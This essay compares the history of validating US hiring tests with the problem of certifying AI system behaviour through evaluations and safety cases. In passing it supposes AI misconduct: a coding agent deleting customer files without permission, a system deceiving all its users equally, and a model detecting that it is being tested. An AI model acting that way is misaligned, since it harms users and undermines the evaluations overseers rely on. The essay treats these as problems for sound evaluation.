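# What Decades of Validating Employment Tests Teach About Certifying AI Behavior

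## How US law came to demand proof that a hiring test works

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a hiring test that disproportionately excludes Black workers unless the employer can show that the test is related to the job. The decision turned validation, psychologists' term for checking whether test scores mean anything, into a legal duty. Employers, their consultants and their opponents in court have argued ever since about how to do it, and many of the studies they produced failed. That record is now relevant to AI, because developers also test their systems and ask other people to draw conclusions from the scores.

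The case came from the Dan River Steam Station, a power plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the company had openly confined Black workers to one of its five departments, Labor, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the other four. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for initial assignment to any department except Labor. When it dropped the racial rule in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, it added two professionally prepared tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor.

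In September 1965 the company began letting current employees without a diploma qualify for better jobs by passing two commercial tests. These were the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which its publisher sold as a measure of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The tests were harder to pass than the diploma requirement they replaced was to meet, because the company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, which about half of all graduates would have failed to reach.

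Duke Power had not studied whether employees with diplomas or higher test scores did better work at the plant. A vice president testified that the company adopted the requirements because it judged that they would generally improve the quality of the work force. The plant's own history was evidence against that judgment. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, nongraduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the white work force as a whole.

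The figures the Court used to show unequal effect came from outside Duke. The Court noted that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Those pass rates, which later accounts often attribute to Duke's own applicants, came from a different case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the employment part of the Act. For the diploma requirement, the Court used the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. The gaps were still large enough that the lower court's majority and its dissenter both accepted that white workers did far better on the requirements.

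The judges disagreed about whether the Act prohibited only intentional discrimination. The trial court had ruled for the company. The court of appeals found no racial purpose behind the diploma rule or the tests and concluded that, without such a purpose, the Act permitted them. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment without dissent, with one justice not taking part. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the company might have meant well, and cited its payment of two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school as a sign of this. But good intent was not enough, he wrote, because Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices and had put on the employer the burden of showing that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". A test had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the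 abstract".

Duke's confidence in general tests was ordinary for its time. As the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) recounts, the US Army tested about 1.75 million men during the First World War, and by 1923 there were 40 intelligence tests on the market. Employers began using tests too. The psychologists who built the employment tests of the 1920s soon found that they failed fairly consistently to predict which employees would do better, and one study of executives found a negative correlation between intelligence scores and success. Testing professionals therefore knew early that a test needs validating, but the public was generally content to assume that a test of ability must be sufficiently related to performance.

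### The testing clause and the first guidelines

Duke also had an argument from the text of the law. Section 703(h) of Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, lets an employer give and act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test" as long as the test, its administration or the action taken on the results "is not designed, intended or used to discriminate" (U.S. Code, 1995). Professionals had written both the Wonderlic and the Bennett, so if "professionally developed" meant only that, Duke had a strong defense.

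The clause grew out of senators' alarm over *Myart v. Motorola*, a case that a hearing examiner in Illinois decided while the Senate was debating the bill. Several senators took the decision to mean that an employer could never use a standardized test on which white candidates outscored Black ones, whatever the business needed. Senator John Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed tests. Supporters of the bill objected that his wording would protect any test designed by a professional, "whether it was a good test or not". The Senate voted the amendment down and two days later adopted a substitute from Tower, which became section 703(h).

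In August 1966 the EEOC issued guidelines that gave the phrase a meaning unfavorable to Duke. They defined a professionally developed ability test as one that fairly measured the knowledge or skills a particular job required, or that gave the employer a fair chance to measure an applicant's ability to do that job. Authorship by someone "claiming expertise in test preparation" did not by itself justify using a test. In August 1970 the EEOC went further and asked employers for data showing that the test predicted, or correlated significantly with, important elements of behavior on the job.

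In *Griggs* the Court gave this interpretation "great deference" and found that the Senate debate supported it. Employers could therefore no longer defend a test by citing its author's reputation. Section 703(h) covers only tests, so it did not protect diploma requirements, but the Court held them to the same standard. The employer had to show that the requirement was related to performance in the job in question.

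*Griggs* was an easy case in one respect, because Duke had no validation study to defend. Later cases, such as *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), were harder because employers presented studies and judges had to decide whether those studies were any good.

### The Uniform Guidelines of 1978

Employers and judges needed rules for proving that a hiring test works, and by 1978 the federal government had two different sets. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice replaced them with one, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the *Uniform Guidelines*, using any selection procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure or met a fallback provision for unvalidated ones. A selection procedure is any test, interview,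 requirement or score that an employer uses to decide whom to hire or promote. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, and enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of it.

The Guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if the test has an adverse impact. They encourage other employers to use valid procedures too, but a test that picks people no better than a coin toss doesn't violate them if it rejects every group at the same rate. Congress wrote Title VII to stop discrimination, and the law improved tests only as a by-product.

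The four agencies also intended their validation rules to agree with the generally accepted standards of psychologists, and they cited the testing standards that the American Psychological Association and two educational bodies had published in 1974. They allowed for new kinds of evidence as the profession came to accept them. Relying on professional standards gave the rules technical content that judges could not have supplied, and it also meant that hiring lawsuits would depend on disputes among expert witnesses.

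In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not repeal the duty itself, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991 after a dispute over what each side must prove.

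### Wards Cove and the Act of 1991

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1989, concerned jobs at salmon canneries in Alaska. The cannery line workers were mostly Filipino and Alaska Native. The better-paid jobs off the line went mostly to white workers, whom the companies recruited in winter through offices in Washington and Oregon. The two groups had separate dormitories and mess halls. A class of nonwhite workers sued in 1974, blaming the racial division on nepotism, separate hiring channels, a preference for rehiring past employees and other practices.

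The Court ruled five to four for the companies on several points. It rejected the workers' main statistic, which compared the racial makeup of the cannery jobs with that of the other jobs. The majority said the comparison should generally be with the qualified people in the labor market. Otherwise, it reasoned, any employer with a racially imbalanced department could face a costly defense, and many would adopt quotas to avoid one. The Court also required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity.

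The most important change for validation was to the burden of proof. That term can mean a burden of production, which requires a party to present some evidence, or a burden of persuasion, which requires it to convince the judge. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. Burger's language in *Griggs* had seemed to place both burdens on the employer. The *Wards Cove* majority held that the employer carries only the burden of production, and that references in earlier decisions to an employer's "burden of proof" should have meant only that. The worker carries the burden of persuasion throughout. The majority also described the required justification in softer terms, saying that the practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential.

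Suppose an employer tests 40 clerks, compares their scores with their supervisors' ratings and finds a weak positive relationship that could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't settle whether the test works. Under *Wards Cove*, the employer can keep using the test, because it has produced its evidence and the worker cannot prove the test useless. If the employer carries the burden of persuasion, it loses the case with the same study. Validation studies are often inconclusive, so many cases depend on who carries that burden. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, accused the majority of rejecting a longstanding rule of law.

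The U.S. Congress's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* moved the burden of persuasion back to the employer. It opens with a finding that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections, and one of its stated purposes is to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that the Act still requires workers to identify a specific practice.

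A claim that gets as far as trial now goes through three steps:

1. **Impact.** The worker must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact, the statute's term for the effect that the Guidelines call adverse impact.
2. **Job-relatedness.** The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
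3. **Alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would have less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The Office of Legal Counsel reads this step as requiring an alternative that works equally well.

Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so although the statute establishes who must prove the connection between a test and a job, it does not specify how strong the connection must be. That question has been left largely to the Guidelines and the psychologists.

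### What counts as evidence

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading and use of a test score, so it is a property of the use rather than of the test itself. The Bennett test, with the same questions and scoring key, might be a sensible way to choose maintenance mechanics and a silly way to choose bookkeepers. The use matters even within one job. Under the Guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking candidates from first to last. "A valid test" is shorthand for a test whose scores are valid for a particular use, and it causes trouble when people forget this.

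The Guidelines recognize three kinds of study that can supply the evidence. Take a bank that hires tellers.

- **Content evidence** shows that the tasks in a test are a fair sample of the work, as when the bank studies what its tellers do all day and then has candidates count and balance a practice cash drawer.
- **Criterion evidence** shows that scores are statistically related to a measure of later conduct or performance, as when the bank compares tellers' scores with the cash shortages at their windows over the following year.
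- **Construct evidence** shows that a test measures the unobservable trait it is named for, and that the trait matters in the job, as when the bank gives candidates an honesty questionnaire and has to establish that high scorers are honest, and not merely good at guessing which answers a bank likes.

The outcome a test is supposed to predict, here the cash shortages, is called the criterion. The three kinds of evidence can disagree. A candidate may balance the practice drawer perfectly and steal from the real one, so the test can measure skill accurately without predicting the conduct the bank most needs to know about.

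### The same problem with AI systems

Much of what people want to know about an AI system is like the second half of the teller problem. An AI evaluation is a test that estimates what a system can do or how it tends to behave. Skill is easier to establish, because a model that solves a hard programming problem in a test can solve that problem. A claim about behavior might be that a coding agent will not delete a customer's files without permission, or that it will report its own mistakes. Such a claim also covers deployment, the period after release when real users give the system work that no tester thought of.

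Certifying a system's behavior means telling people who will rely on the claim that the behavior meets a stated standard. A developer, an outside auditor, or a government might make this claim. The simplest evidence they usually offer today is a test score, such as the share of trials in which a model refused a dangerous request. Developers collect these scores in a system card, a report published with a model that describes its tests and the results. Some also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

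Under the standards that grew out of *Griggs*, a developer that offers only a test score is in the position Duke Power was in in 1965, when it used hiring tests without studying whether they predicted job performance. Excellent people may have built the test carefully, but the EEOC had rejected that defense by 1966. A system card helps by adding detail about the testing, but a hundred scores with no known connection to conduct in deployment are not much better than one. A safety case is the most promising of these forms because its writer has to name a use and argue for it. But if the argument rests on test scores that nobody has validated for that use, it has the same weakness as a score alone.

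The bank's three studies have fairly close counterparts in AI testing. Evaluators could check whether the test tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask the system to do, whether systems that misbehave more under test also misbehave more after release, and whether a test with "honesty" in its name measures honesty. These studies might still fail in practice. A bank can watch hundreds of tellers for a year, each a separate person, while a developer may have one new model and a few weeks. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Each method has to be examined separately to see whether it still works under these conditions. The question throughout is what evidence would justify the claim that an AI system behaves as intended.

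## Adverse impact, the measurement that triggers the demand for proof

Under the *Uniform Guidelines*, an employer must provide evidence that a test is valid if the test has an adverse impact. To measure adverse impact, an investigator needs to know only how many people from each group applied and how many the employer selected, not what is on the test or what the job involves.

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The usual threshold is a ratio of 0.8, set by the four-fifths rule (29 CFR 1607.4(D); EEOC, 2024).

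*Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies' answers to employers' questions, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants.

- The white selection rate is 48/80, or 60%.
- The Black selection rate is 12/40, or 30%.
- The impact ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, which is well below 0.8.

The arithmetic is the same when software selects applicants. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) reused these numbers for a personality test scored by an algorithm.

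The agencies wrote that they intended the rule as a rule of thumb to keep their own attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition.

### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A ratio of 0.5 could come from thousands of decisions or from three. A significance test deals with this by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed if both groups really had the same prospects. The usual version for two selection rates is

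z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The result, z, is the gap measured in standard deviations, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Chance produces a z beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspect in large samples, and Lorman's *Evaluating the statistical and economic significance of statistical evidence in employment discrimination* describes how experts in employment cases rely on that passage.

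The two methods agree about the agencies' example, but it is easy to construct cases where they don't.

| Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.5 | Fails | 3.1 | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.9 | Passes | 7.1 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Fails | 0.9 | No |

With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance would typically move the gap by about 0.7 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is almost certainly real. It also means that group B got 500 fewer jobs than group A. With 10 applicants in each group, the gap means very little. If the employer had chosen 8 of the 20 applicants at random, one group would have got at least two more places than the other about 65% of the time.

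The four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance also disagree in real cases. In a promotion case that Justia reproduces, the employer promoted 70 of 501 white candidates and 5 of 63 Black candidates. The Black candidates' promotion rate was a little more than half the white candidates', which clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference was only 1.34 standard deviations.

The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a later copy of the 1979 answers, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants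 and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is 0.75 of the white rate, but one more Black hire in place of a white one would make it the higher of the two, so the agencies would not ask for a validity study unless the lower rate persisted long enough to form a pattern.

### The case for a crude rule, and what software made of it

The agencies did not use the significance test alone, even though it accounts for sample size, because it often misses a large real difference when the numbers are small. Suppose an employer selects 6 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, as in the agencies' example, but z is only 1.35. Many employers hire on this scale, and nearly all of them would pass a significance test. Employers can also calculate the ratio without a statistician.

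*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that the rule can produce large statistical errors of both kinds, flagging employers who treat groups alike and passing employers who do not. For example, if two groups of 10 applicants each have the same 40% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about two times in three. False alarms are tolerable in a screening rule if the next step is inexpensive, but here the next step may be an expensive validation study. The rule is therefore defensible only if a low ratio leads first to collecting more data, as the agencies said it should.

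Computer scientists later adopted the ratio without most of these qualifications. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces the borrowed version to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio of favorable outcomes was 0.8 or less. That definition treats a low ratio as conclusive, whereas under the Guidelines it is evidence that an agency will generally take seriously and that the employer can still answer by showing that the test is job-related. The definition also compares a minority group with the majority, while the Guidelines compare each group with the group that had the highest selection rate. If the majority group is at a disadvantage, the borrowed ratio rises above 1 and the disparity goes undetected.

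Watkins and colleagues then examined seven software toolkits for checking the fairness of AI models and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. Audit-AI described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas applied the same range to false positive rates and issued a "pass" for results inside it. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, and one data scientist who found none there took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit and used that.

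The criticism is right about the toolkits. A developer who reads "pass" may think a legal question is settled, even though courts give more weight to significance tests and then ask about job-relatedness. But Watkins and colleagues go too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the trial court implicitly found adverse impact under the 80% rule, and the employer did not contest it.

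### A balanced total does not excuse a biased step

In *Teal*, Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the jobs permanently, they first had to pass a written examination, and all four failed. The pass rate was 54.17% for the 48 Black candidates and 79.54% for the 259 white candidates, which gives an impact ratio of 0.68. The state had apparently already lowered the passing score to reduce the gap.

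More than a year after the four employees sued, and about a month before trial, the state made its promotions from the list of people who had passed. It promoted 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%). The process as a whole favored Black candidates, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense. It said it should not have to prove that the examination was job-related, because the final result harmed no group.

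The Supreme Court rejected the defense by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individual employees and guarantees each the chance to compete on job-related criteria. The examination had removed these four from consideration, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore their chance to compete. The state therefore had to show that the examination measured skills a supervisor needs.

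Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that since the employees had built their case on figures about a group, the employer should be free to answer with figures about the same group, and those figures showed no harm. He had a point about the method of proof, because adverse impact is a property of groups, and nobody can compute a selection rate for Winnie Teal alone. But when failing the first step ends the process, an employer can't answer a complaint about that step with group figures for the final one. Generous selection later doesn't help people who have already been eliminated.

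Under the Guidelines' bottom-line policy, if the total process has no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine its parts or expect the employer to validate them. Connecticut tried to rely on this policy, but the Court said it governed only how agencies direct their enforcement efforts. A busy regulator may have good reason to look elsewhere when the total is balanced, but that balance doesn't show that a rejected candidate was treated fairly.

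An average score for an AI system raises a similar problem. Suppose a system gets 95% of its requests in English and handles 99.5% of them correctly. The other 5% are in a second language, and it handles 80% of those correctly. Its overall success rate is 98.5%, which looks excellent even though the system fails on one in five requests in the second language. The closest parallel to *Teal* is a safety filter that wrongly blocks some second-language users before the main model receives their requests. The blocked users don't benefit from how well the main model serves everyone else.

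Title VII's wording about individuals does not govern a claim that an AI system behaves as intended, but the reasoning still applies if people in each context will rely on the claim. An average is good enough when the same person encounters every context and the failures are interchangeable, as with small delays that even out over a week. If the failures are concentrated in the one language a hospital's patients speak, the average is a poor basis for telling that hospital the system is reliable.

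### Unequal failure among an AI system's users

Employers usually reject a substantial share of applicants, so the ratio of selection rates between groups can vary widely. AI systems often succeed at nearly everything in a test, which makes the same ratio almost useless. If a system completes tasks correctly for 99.5% of users in one group and 98% in another, the ratio of success rates is 0.985, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But the failure rates are 0.5% and 2%, so the system fails the second group four times as often. The second group's success rate would have to drop below 79.6% to violate the four-fifths rule, and the system would then be failing that group about 41 times as often as the first.

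A known weakness of the four-fifths rule, noted by Watkins and colleagues, is that the same data produce a different ratio when the unfavorable outcome is counted instead of the favorable one. The agencies had seen the problem by 1979. In one example from the EEOC's answers, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, which easily pass the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures came from a large national sample and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

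The figures in a Boston case were even closer to the AI numbers. From 1999 to 2006 the city's police department tested officers' and applicants' hair for drugs. According to Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston*, more than 99% of white people and more than 98% of Black people tested negative. JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans* recounts that the trial court ruled for the city because it thought a difference of one percentage point was too small to be practically significant. In 2014 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the officers had established a disparate impact and sent the case back for a decision on job-relatedness and alternatives.

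The appeals court declined to require practical significance. Maatman and Riley (2014) quote two of its reasons for thinking this safe. First, small differences rarely reach statistical significance without a large sample, so most would never support a lawsuit. Second, an employer can still win by showing that its test is job-related.

Only the employer's defense carries over easily to AI. Large samples are scarce in hiring, but an evaluator can run a model on 100,000 prompts per group. At that scale, success rates of 99.5% and 99.4% differ by about three standard deviations, although the gap is one extra failure per thousand tasks. If the evaluator runs only 200 prompts per group, rates of 99.5% and 98% mean one failure against four, which chance could easily produce. A significance test can establish that a gap is real, but someone still has to decide whether it matters, based on the consequences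 of a failure. One extra wrong drug dose per thousand tasks matters, even though one extra typing error would be trivial.

A useful report would therefore give the number of trials and failures for each group, along with the difference and the ratio between the failure rates. The ratio of failure rates can also mislead by itself, since two failures in a million is double the rate of one in a million.

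Choosing the groups to compare is harder for AI than for hiring. The Guidelines list the races, sexes and ethnic groups to compare, and excuse employers from comparing very small groups. No such list exists for the users of an AI system, who differ by language, dialect, age, disability, profession and much else, and an evaluator who picks the wrong categories may miss the failure. Comparing every possible group would produce false alarms. An evaluator who makes 100 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five, even if the system treats everyone equally well.

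Evaluators have one advantage over employers, who cannot test the same applicant twice with a different background. They can give a model the same task in two languages, or with two descriptions of the user, and compare the results directly. But the tools do not always make such comparisons easy. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used hiring data to examine eight tools that automate the building of machine-learning models and found that very few had dashboards showing how results differed between groups.

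### Finding harm and deciding who owes proof

Employment law uses adverse impact both to identify groups that a test harms more than others and to determine when an employer has to produce a validation study. The same calculation can serve both purposes because the law is aimed at discrimination, so it doesn't require employers to validate a test, even a useless one, that affects all groups equally.

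Evaluators can check AI systems for unequal harm in the same way, by comparing failure rates across languages and kinds of user, provided they count failures and keep the contexts separate. They should be wary of making equal rates a target, because a developer can equalize two failure rates by making the system worse for the group it served well. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a related complaint about employment law, arguing that the Guidelines pressure employers into race-based decisions, as Mealey's reported in *Justice Department Says EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are 'Unconstitutional'* (2026).

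AI certification has no good counterpart to adverse impact as a trigger for demanding proof. A coding agent that deletes files without permission in 2% of tasks, whoever is using it, has an impact ratio of 1. Under a rule copied from the Guidelines, its developer would not have to provide further evidence, although every customer has reason to want some. Such a rule would be most dangerous for the failures people worry about most, such as a system that deceives all its users equally.

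For AI, a developer's claim and the harm that would follow if it were false should trigger the demand for proof. A developer that tells customers an agent will not delete their files should have to support that statement, even if the deletions affect all groups equally. Differences between groups still help determine which groups the evidence must come from. If a system fails four times as often in Portuguese as in English, tests in English cannot support a claim about how it behaves in Portuguese.

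## Whether the test samples the work

Content evidence shows that a test's tasks are a fair sample of the work. Employers like it because they don't have to hire people first and wait to see how they perform. They must, however, document what the job consists of and how they developed the test from it. Courts closely examined how employers had done this in two New York cases, one about police officers and one about teachers.

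### Building a police exam

On June 30, 1979, 36,797 people took Exam No. 8155 to join New York City's police force. Newman's (1980) appeals court opinion in *Guardians Ass'n of New York City Police Dept* describes how the city prepared the exam. The city began with a job analysis, a documented study of what a job involves and demands. Officials interviewed 49 officers and 49 supervisors and listed 71 tasks. A panel of seven cut the list to 42 by removing duplicates and tasks too specialized for a recruit. The city then asked 5,600 officers how often they did each task, how important it was and how long it took, and 2,600 replied. College faculty who watched officers through full shifts generally confirmed the list.

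The city then grouped the tasks into five clusters, such as making arrests and helping people, and asked a separate panel of officers for each cluster to identify the abilities it required. The first panel named five: recalling facts, filling out forms, applying definitions of crimes, following written procedures, and human relations. The other four panels adopted that list and only set their own percentages for it.

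Those percentages determined how many of the exam's 100 questions each ability would get. The city multiplied an ability's share of each cluster by the weight of the tasks in that cluster, then added up the results:

questions for an ability = 100 × Σ (weight of cluster × ability's share of cluster)

Suppose a job had only two clusters, arrests with 60% of the weight and station house work with 40%. If filling out forms made up 5% of the first and 20% of the second, a 100-question exam would have 100 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 11 questions on forms. The real exam had 9 questions on forms, 15 on recalling facts, 14 on criminal law, 32 on procedures and 30 on human relations.

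The city was less careful about writing the questions. Eleven police officers wrote them, often from Police Academy materials and without seeing the ranked tasks or the descriptions of the abilities. Personnel staff who had both documents then discarded, revised and added questions, and six police experts reviewed the result. Nobody tried the questions on a sample of people before the exam. The city gave one point for each correct answer and ranked the applicants by score.

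Among applicants who stated their race, 45.9% of white applicants passed, compared with 17% of Black and 20.5% of Hispanic applicants. Associations of Black and Hispanic officers sued, and the city had to prove that the exam was job-related.

### Five requirements for a content-valid exam

The appeals court decided *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* in 1980. The full opinion, which Go Syfert's *Guardians Ass'n of the New York City Police Dep't* reproduces, draws five requirements from the *Uniform Guidelines* for an exam that has adverse impact and rests on content evidence:

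1. The test makers conducted a suitable job analysis.
2. They used reasonable competence in constructing the test.
3. The content of the test is related to the content of the job.
4. The content of the test is representative of the content of the job.
5. The scoring system usefully selects the applicants who can do the job better.

The exam barely met the first four requirements. The court complained that some task descriptions, such as "Performs duties in hostage situations", conveyed almost nothing, and that no panel had explained which tasks called for which abilities. It called the officers who wrote the questions amateurs at constructing tests. But it found that the exam measured three abilities that police work plainly requires: remembering details, filling out forms and applying rules to facts. The city lost on the fifth requirement because it could not justify how it set the pass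 mark or its use of single-point differences to rank people.

For the fourth requirement, the court asked only that a test measure important parts of the job, where measurement is feasible, and that its format add no needless distortion, such as a reading level higher than the work demands. An exam could therefore leave out common sense or the ability to resist provocation. The federal government had argued for a much stricter rule, under which an exam should cover every ability the job requires, each in its proper proportion. The court replied that nobody could build such an exam, because some abilities can't be validly tested.

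That rule was reasonable for a city that also gave its applicants a psychological test and investigated their character, but it would be a poor one for certifying AI behavior. If a developer tests what it can easily measure and leaves out how a system reacts to provocation, it may not be testing the behavior it wants to certify.

### Why two teaching exams failed and a third survived

In 1996, Black and Latino teachers sued over the exams that New York required for a teaching license. The case, *Gulino v. Board of Education*, was still open in October 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Gulino v. New York City Board of Education*. Courts in the case have ruled on four exams. The oldest, the National Teacher Examination Core Battery, survived because the trial and appeals courts agreed its makers had properly validated it. Two versions of its successor, the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST),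 failed, but the Academic Literacy Skills Test (ALST), which replaced them, survived.

The first LAST also survived initially, when a trial judge found it job-related in 2003. The appeals court sent the question back in 2006 because she had not applied the *Guardians* requirements, and the test failed under them in 2012. In June 2015, the judge who had taken over the case ruled against the second version in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (Wood, 2015) for the same basic reason: its makers had never found out what teachers do.

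The LAST began with a state task force, which decided in 1988 that every teacher should understand the liberal arts. To build the second version, the testing company revised the outline of the first and consulted documents about college course requirements. It then asked 500 teachers to rate the importance of the knowledge and skills in its outline. The 320 who replied said most of them were of great importance, and the school board's expert argued that these ratings were sufficient proof.

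Wood disagreed, using an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that reading comprehension has an importance of 9 for teaching, logical reasoning 4 and leadership 20. A survey that asks teachers only about the first two will make reading comprehension look most important, and the teachers can't correct the mistake because nobody has asked them about leadership. She told the company to start by interviewing teachers, watching them work or asking them open-ended questions, and only then work out which skills the tasks require. Because the company had skipped this, she could not judge whether the exam was related to the job or representative of it, and the exam failed all five requirements.

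Two months later, in a second opinion titled *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al*, Wood (2015) upheld the ALST, a test of reading and of writing about texts. JURIST's *Federal judge rules New York teacher exam not discriminatory* (2015) reported that 41% of African American and 46% of Hispanic candidates had passed it. The court's neutral expert thought the test's makers had not properly validated it.

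This time there was a job analysis, but the testing company, Pearson, had already drafted its outline of the exam when it hired another firm, HumRRO, to study teachers' tasks. HumRRO listed 105 tasks and got usable answers about them from 1,655 teachers. Some of the teachers named critical tasks that the list did not cover well, including grading schoolwork and managing students with behavioral problems. HumRRO recommended adding these to future surveys but did not change the list. None of the 25 educators it had assembled to review the tasks identified as Black or Latino. Wood said that flaws in this process might have been reason to reject the exam if the exam had depended on the job analysis.

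Wood instead accepted New York's new education standards as a substitute for a job analysis. The standards detailed how teachers should teach and what students should learn, and the state had adopted them as part of school reforms for which it won almost $700 million in federal money. Pearson had taken the exam's contents almost directly from the standards for students. Wood reasoned that current teachers could not yet describe the job because the state was changing it. She warned that this situation might be unique, and that in most cases documents would not replace information from the people who do the work.

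Wood's three rulings are consistent, but the one in favor of the ALST was narrow. The state had written down what the job would be, and the exam matched that description. Nobody had to show that teachers who passed the exam taught better than those who failed, which content evidence cannot show.

### Traits cannot be sampled

Under the Guidelines (29 CFR 1607.14(C)(1)), an employer can use content evidence to support a test of knowledge, skills or abilities, but not a test of a trait that someone has to infer, such as intelligence, personality, common sense, judgment or leadership. A test maker can collect arrest forms and draw a sample of them, but can't sample judgment the same way. The test maker has to decide which behavior counts as good judgment, and a content study doesn't test whether that decision is right.

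An employer defending a test of a trait needs construct evidence, which under the Guidelines includes data showing that scores predict job performance. The *Guardians* court noted that "Content validation is generally feasible while construct validation is frequently impossible", so the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which kind of validation the test needs.

The court also thought that the Guidelines drew the line too sharply. Filling out a form and exercising judgment both take some thought, so the court placed them on a continuum. It allowed content evidence for a somewhat abstract ability if nothing more observable would capture what the job requires, but demanded stronger evidence as abilities became more abstract. It still required construct evidence for general qualities that matter no more in one job than in any other. The regulation's ban is therefore less strict for abilities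 in the middle of the continuum, at least in courts that follow *Guardians*.

Honesty is a trait that evaluators can't observe directly. Suppose a developer writes 500 questions that tempt a model to lie, and a panel of experts agrees that every one of them involves honesty. A high score would still not establish that the model is honest, because the experts have only agreed on what the questions appear to test. The developer would do better to make a narrower claim, such as that its coding agent tells the user when code has failed a test. Evaluators can observe that conduct, list the situations in which it comes up, and sample them. The results would support the claim about failed tests, but not a claim about how the same model describes a used car to a buyer.

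Even a narrow test can measure the wrong thing, as the police exam's 30 human relations questions did. The city did not want to reward applicants for what they already knew, so it printed a set of do's and don'ts before each group of questions. Applicants then only had to apply the written rules, so someone with terrible instincts for dealing with a mentally ill person could still pick the right answers. The court concluded that the questions measured human relations skill only slightly. An honesty test that instructs the model to admit its mistakes has the same fault, because it mostly measures whether the model follows an instruction that real users may never give.

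### Whether a general-purpose system has a job

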